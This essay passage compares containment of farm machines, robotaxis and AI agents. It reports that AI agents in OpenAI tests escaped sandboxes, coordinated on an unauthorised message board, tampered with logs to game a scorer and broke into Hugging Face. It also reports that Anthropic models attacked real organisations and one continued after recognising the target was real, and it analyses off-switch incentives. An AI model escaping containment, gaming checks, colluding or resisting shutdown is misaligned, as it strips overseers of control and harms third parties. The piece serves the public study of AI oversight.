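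That change is compatible with making a car wait for a human after a crash like Cruise's, where a car that waited would not have dragged anyone. After a collision, the software may be wrong about something as basic as where a person is, and moving again could kill them. At a dark junction, the cars had already shown thousands of times that they could take their turn. It would make sense to require human confirmation after any possible contact with a person, and much less often for routine hesitation. Even then, a stationary car may have to move to let an ambulance through, so somebody nearby needs to be able to look underneath it.

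### The rules that followed

California adopted rules in April 2026 that required makers of driverless cars to certify, from 1 July, that emergency services could reach remote staff within 30 seconds, by telephone or through a voice device on the car. The staff must be able to immobilise the car and also to get it out of the way, either by having it move as a responder directs or by letting the responder move it.

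Emergency officials can also send a geofencing message that closes an area to robotaxis. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that cars already inside must leave and no others may enter. The maker has two minutes to issue the order to its fleet, but clearing the area may take longer. A car going 25 mph (40 km/h) can travel 1.3 km in two minutes, so it could reach a fire before receiving the order.

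This is an operating zone that officials can redraw while the machines are at work. It works well around a burning building, but it would have been much less useful in the power cut, because an order to leave a third of the city would have sent many cars through the dark junctions at once.

The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) also intervened, writing to developers on 8 July about driverless vehicles that had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) identified Waymo as the letter's main target. The letter gave no count of the incidents and set no new technical requirement, but NHTSA said it would continue to use its enforcement powers.

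NHTSA's argument also rules out excluding emergency scenes from the operational design domain and having cars stop when they meet one. A car can't know at the start of a trip where a fire will break out, and stopping in front of the fire engine is itself the problem. NHTSA insisted that such scenes were not rare "edge cases" and called the inability to handle them a "functional insufficiency", a term Koopman had also used in analysing the Cruise crash.

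California's governor signed another law, SB 1246, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2028. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), makers will have to send local technicians immediately after a crash or a request from responders, and tell local authorities where their cars are during a fleetwide failure. They will also need enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. The capacity requirement addresses part of the December backlog, but in the hypothetical fleet, a perfect connection to all 1,000 cars would not help if only 20 people were there to answer.

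The technicians address another complaint that arose from the power cut. At a city hearing reported by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied too much on emergency crews to move its stalled cars. According to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), the new law lets cities seek penalties of up to $10,000 per vehicle, but only if a car blocks emergency work for more than 30 minutes. The penalty would not apply to a car that delayed a fire engine for ten minutes, although someone could die because of the delay. The quarterly reports that manufacturers must file may be more useful, because the state will publish summaries for each company.

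### Robotaxis have boundaries too

A defender of restriction could reply that robotaxis work in a restricted environment rather than an open one. They operate inside mapped areas, and California requires makers to certify that their cars are designed so that they cannot drive themselves outside the stated domain. The DMV can also limit a fleet's size, where and how fast it drives, or the weather it drives in. A company can test its cars repeatedly at the same junctions and keep them off roads they handle badly, much as a farmer can choose a field without a footpath.

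Restricting where a car can drive makes testing manageable and keeps a car that works in San Francisco off a snowy mountain road, but it does little to control what happens inside the boundary. During the power cut, the street map was still accurate. The Cruise car was travelling below the speed limit on an ordinary city street when it hit the pedestrian.

The injury record inside these areas is nevertheless encouraging. In a peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. They divided the crashes in Waymo's mandatory reports to NHTSA by the miles its cars had driven with nobody at the wheel up to January 2025. For the human rate, they used crash records and mileage for similar vehicles on the same types of road in the same places.

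Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving any reported injury, an airbag deployment or a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions; those with a reported injury were 96 per cent less frequent (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent). The researchers found no type of crash in which Waymo did significantly worse.

The study's researchers worked for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage. People don't report every minor crash to the police, so the human rate for slight injuries is uncertain. Airbag deployments are harder to overlook, and Waymo's rate of these in junction collisions was 91 per cent lower than the human rate. Deaths are too rare for a useful comparison because human drivers would have had only about 0.7 over this distance, at the American average of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles. The data also predate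 the power cut and most of Waymo's expansion to the 11 American cities where Axios reported driverless service in July 2026. Crash rates also exclude the harm done when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and it arrives late.

The study compared Waymo with human drivers on the same kinds of road in the same places, so an easy location can't explain most of the difference. Some of it could still come from restrictions on the service, for example if Waymo suspends it in a storm while other people keep driving. The rest has to come from the driving system, including the remote staff who help it.

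A better test would compare the same software with local drivers as it moves into new cities. If its safety advantage shrank in each new city and then recovered as the company refined its maps, much of the safety would depend on knowing the area. If the advantage held from the first month, even in unfamiliar weather, more of it would come from general driving ability. Regulators could ask companies for these figures for each city over time.

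The evidence so far suggests that safety on public roads and in shared workplaces depends much more on sensors than it does on a farm. A combine with its sensors covered would hurt nobody in an empty field, but a robotaxi with covered sensors would be dangerous at the first junction, however accurate its map.

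## AI agents that act through computer networks

A robotaxi's boundary keeps the car in one city, but it is hard to say what the equivalent would be for an AI agent. Such a program, usually built around a large language model, might run commands, read web pages or send messages. The first of the four premises behind a restricted domain is false for a general-purpose agent, because it takes on whatever its user asks for and nobody can list its tasks in advance.

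An AI agent's network access determines what it can affect. An agent running on a computer in a locked room can change a file on another continent if it has a connection and a password. A combine stops cutting wheat when someone shuts it down, but an agent's actions may still have effects after someone stops it. Stopping the agent does not recall emails it has sent or end programs it started on other computers.

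### The harvester and the agent

| | Harvester | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The surveyed edge of a field, which seldom changes during a season | Every connection and password it can use, which may change with any software update |
| Noticing | A supervisor can see the machine drift off its line | A harmful step can look like an ordinary one in a long log |
| Speed | At 2 m/s, it stops about 3 m after the supervisor presses the button | Many copies can act at once, day and night |
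| Obedience | Its controller has no model of the stop button | It may work out that somebody can stop it, and act on that |
| Safe state | Standing still with its tools at rest | Stopping may not be enough, because its changes to other computers remain |

A combine leaves its field only by accident, but an agent that can't finish its task may keep trying different ways past a restriction. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 finds a gap. If 1,200 agents make 100 attempts each, about 12 attempts will succeed on average, and the chance that none will is about six in a million. If the agents can leave messages for one another, they can all use a gap that one of them finds.

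### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolated environments called sandboxes to contain them. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got out of the sandboxes and reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

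The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, after inferring that it might hold answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, 93 per cent were among those 198. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting results by forbidden means. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the agents' actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

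OpenAI let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days' work at the company for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours, the agents found a general way to cheat. They then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept it, partly by tampering with logs.

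About 700 agents took part in the attack and the board carried more than 70,000 messages, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. That is about one message every nine seconds over the seven days the investigators covered, so a supervisor would have struggled even to read them. The log may also be unreliable, because noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its own monitors use, so the two claims may concern different records.

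Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed signals and failed to stop the agents before the attack. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity. They traced it to agents in the same kind of test, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. This is like a farm supervisor seeing a combine drift and not pressing the stop button. OpenAI found more serious damage on 5 July, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, a day before agents reached the internet again. It next noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began.

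Ending a run did not undo what its agents had done. On 19 July, agents in a separate run, using a different model, found material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access to an OpenAI system. Responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, which excludes the June warning. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board. A passage quoted on the same page describes an agent that judged the activity malicious and took no part, which is encouraging, but its refusal did not stop the other 700 agents.

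### A boundary that people set wrongly

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six runs. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner.

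This resembles a combine working from a wrong map. In their written reasoning, the models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise, and none had to break through a restriction to reach them. But in one case, harmful software that a model had published stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

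When people set a boundary wrongly, the remedy is to check it more carefully. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every internet connection before the tests could have prevented the incidents. At OpenAI, the agents acted against restrictions that were in place. Checking that those restrictions match the plan is not enough, because the plan itself may have a weakness that an agent can find. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its sandboxes.

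An incident can involve both kinds of failure. Anthropic classed its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but the models responded differently from one another to signs that the targets were real. In all four runs that affected one organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real. The wrong boundary explains how Opus 4.7 reached the company, but not why it continued. Anthropic cautioned that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

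The newer model recognised its mistake, which a combine on the wrong side of its map can't do. An agent's understanding can therefore add protection when a boundary fails, but Mythos 5 shows why nobody should depend on it.

### The off-switch game

An AI agent that tries to get around a boundary might also try to prevent people from stopping it. The Kubota combine's controller has no model of its emergency stop, so it cannot work out that disabling the button would let it harvest more wheat. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2017) examined when a machine that could work this out would leave its off switch alone.

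In their game, the machine's objective is to do whatever is best for a person, but it is uncertain whether a particular action would be good. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, and being off is worth 0.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
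| Act at once | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) | 0.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who judges perfectly | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 | 0.6 |
| Defer to a person who errs with probability e | 0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e | 0.6 − e |

A perfect judge allows every good action and blocks every bad one, so deferring to that judge is worth three times as much as acting. A person who errs with probability e sometimes blocks a good action or allows a bad one, which lowers the value of deferring. That value is 0.5 at an error rate of 10 per cent and 0.1 at 50 per cent. For the machine, deferring is better than acting only when e is below 0.4.

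That limit is the machine's own estimate of the chance that its action is bad. More generally, if the machine assigns probability p to an action being good, and p is at least one half, deferring beats acting only when the person's error rate, e, is below 1 − p. A machine that is 99 per cent sure its action is good would, by its own estimate, do better to act than to defer to a person who errs 2 per cent of the time. The machine leaves the switch alone because it is uncertain, so making it more confident weakens the protection.

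### Objections to the game

The machine may overestimate the probability that its action is good. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) showed that a machine built with wrong assumptions about what people value may ignore an instruction to shut down. In the example above, suppose the machine assigns a probability of 0.99 to the action being good, the true probability is 0.6, and the person errs 5 per cent of the time. The machine calculates that acting is worth 0.98 and deferring 0.94, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth 0.2 and deferring 0.55.

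The game also assumes that the machine and the person have the same payoff. Developers often train agents to get a good score instead. If an agent gets 1 for finishing its task and 0 for being off, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the person will stop it if it defers, its expected payoff is 0.7 for deferring and 1 for acting. Being unsure what the person wants gives this agent no reason to defer, because its payoff does not depend on what the person wants.

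The person in the off-switch game judges a single action, but the July message board averaged seven messages a minute. A supervisor who needed ten seconds for each message would have 70 seconds of work every minute and would soon make more errors. The agents could also know things that the supervisor did not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a 2024 paper by Garber and colleagues, shows that a machine with private information may avoid deferring even to a perfectly rational person.

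The game can fairly be read as identifying one good reason for a machine to accept being switched off, rather than as describing today's agents. The July attack does not show agents resisting a shutdown. OpenAI found attempts to deceive its automatic graders but little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. In practice, designers should put the switch where it works regardless of what the agent calculates.

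### A switch outside the agent's control

OpenAI built a kill switch after a model in training got past its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot on 20 September 2026. The new monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later (Business Today, *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*). But the run did not stop automatically as expected, which left staff unsure whether it should stop. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later (NDTV, *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*), enough time for a combine moving at 2 m/s to travel about 18 km.

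The software that runs a model checks the new switch, Control Room, before producing any output, and produces none once somebody has stopped the job. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives 35 seconds as the longest delay between the decision to stop and the end of the output. Output also stops if Control Room fails, just as a combine stops when it loses the heartbeat signal from the supervisor's transmitter. The switch also works like the independent stop circuit on a farm machine, because it doesn't depend on the research job following a command.

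Of the five conditions for a working stop, Control Room helps most with delivering the command and ensuring that it takes effect. It can't detect danger or determine that a run should end. Under rules described in August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes, and staff then had up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. The 35-second delay would be only about 1 per cent of that hour. OpenAI has since shortened the process for the clearest cases. Work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

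The last condition, that the system is safe once it has stopped, is still a problem. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that a stopped job may keep running without new output from the model. A program the agent had already started could therefore continue. CIOL also noted that OpenAI had not published independent test results or a count of how often it had used the switch.

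### When a developer stops its own work

In 2026, developers also paused whole areas of their work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks, then restored limited access with more monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported a further 11-day pause after the September incident in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

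| When | What the developer halted | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | OpenAI: internal access to a long-running model | The model had failed in ways that earlier tests missed |
| 20 to 25 July | OpenAI: the cyber test, then all training and use of the main model behind the attack | The break-in at Hugging Face had ended on 13 July |
| 23 July | Anthropic: all its cyber tests | Models had reached three organisations, the first in April |
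| Announced 18 August | OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, with its largest planned run still on hold | The July attack, and early evidence that a coming model might have critical cyber abilities |
| After 20 September | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training had reached an outside chatbot |

These stops were more like closing a farm after an accident than pressing a button to prevent one. They came after harm had occurred, but they gave the developers time to repair boundaries and add monitoring. Finding everything to stop was also harder than counting the combines in a field. OpenAI reported that the main model's whole family had been shut down by 23 July, then found another version running and shut it down on 29 July.

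A developer may hesitate to pause for the same reason that a farmer keeps harvesting when rain is coming. OpenAI complained that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage while it could not tell whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The article also reported that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training new advanced models by six weeks. Anthropic maintained that the delay was unrelated to any security incident, so it was a postponement rather than an emergency stop.

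### Agents that can still be enclosed

An agent with one task and a few permitted actions can still be enclosed much like a combine. For example, an agent that orders spare parts for a farm might be allowed only to read the stock list and order any of 50 parts from one dealer, for up to €200 a day. The dealer holds each order for a day before sending it. If the agent placed useless orders every day and nobody noticed for a month, the farm would lose at most about €6,000. The delay works like the margin inside a field boundary, because it leaves time to cancel an order before it has any effect.

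By contrast, an agent that can type any command into a computer has about 4 × 10³⁹ possible 20-character commands. Nobody can test them all, or even describe which ones are harmful. The parts agent can meet Robbins' principle that a machine with unknown inputs must have harmless outputs, but this agent cannot.

The limits must be enforced outside the agent. The dealer's system should refuse any order above €200, even if the agent submits it repeatedly. Anthropic thought its models would probably have stayed off the internet if their instructions had clearly stated which systems were out of bounds. Clearer instructions would be an easy improvement, but like a sign at the field gate, they belong last in the order of risk reduction. The boundary also includes every connection the agent is permitted to use. OpenAI concluded that denying its agents direct internet access had not been enough, because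 they could still reach other internal systems.

Enclosing an agent makes it less useful. People want general-purpose agents largely because they can handle tasks that nobody specified. A farmer who wanted the parts agent to negotiate with a new supplier, for example, would have to widen its limits.

### Containment as one layer

Developers now treat containment as one of several layers of protection for their most capable models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI says it aspires to make each document a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

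OpenAI's guidelines combine containment with monitoring and alignment (training models to act as people intend). The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they cover only training, not the use of a finished model. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers should each be able to veto a training run, and that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, which covers the case where a supervisor isn't watching.

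Some evidence suggests that the other layers help. OpenAI found that the instructions and software its customers' agents use could reduce its models' tendency to break into systems during the cyber test more than a hundredfold. It also replayed the July activity through its new monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. These are the company's own tests, and it designed the monitoring after learning what to look for. Even a hundredfold reduction may leave many failures. If one run in ten would otherwise go wrong, 100,000 runs would still produce about 100 failures.

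The layers also cost money. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring models added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run them.

Containment matters most during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that nobody should rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models, and recommends training them without live internet access. When OpenAI employees start using a model for practical work, they can give it access to the internet, internal messages and code, so the company relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding software. Unlike a combine, which can keep its field boundary for its whole working life, a general-purpose agent loses much of its containment when people start using it.

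OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have also suggested limiting the models themselves. InfoCom reported on 1 December that they wanted shared standards to cap how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, with developers proving that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. They argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if people no longer understood what it could do. The caps would reverse envelopment by restricting the machine's abilities instead of its surroundings. The proposal does not settle who would enforce them. It would measure ability partly by how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that such scores are hard to compare between laboratories.
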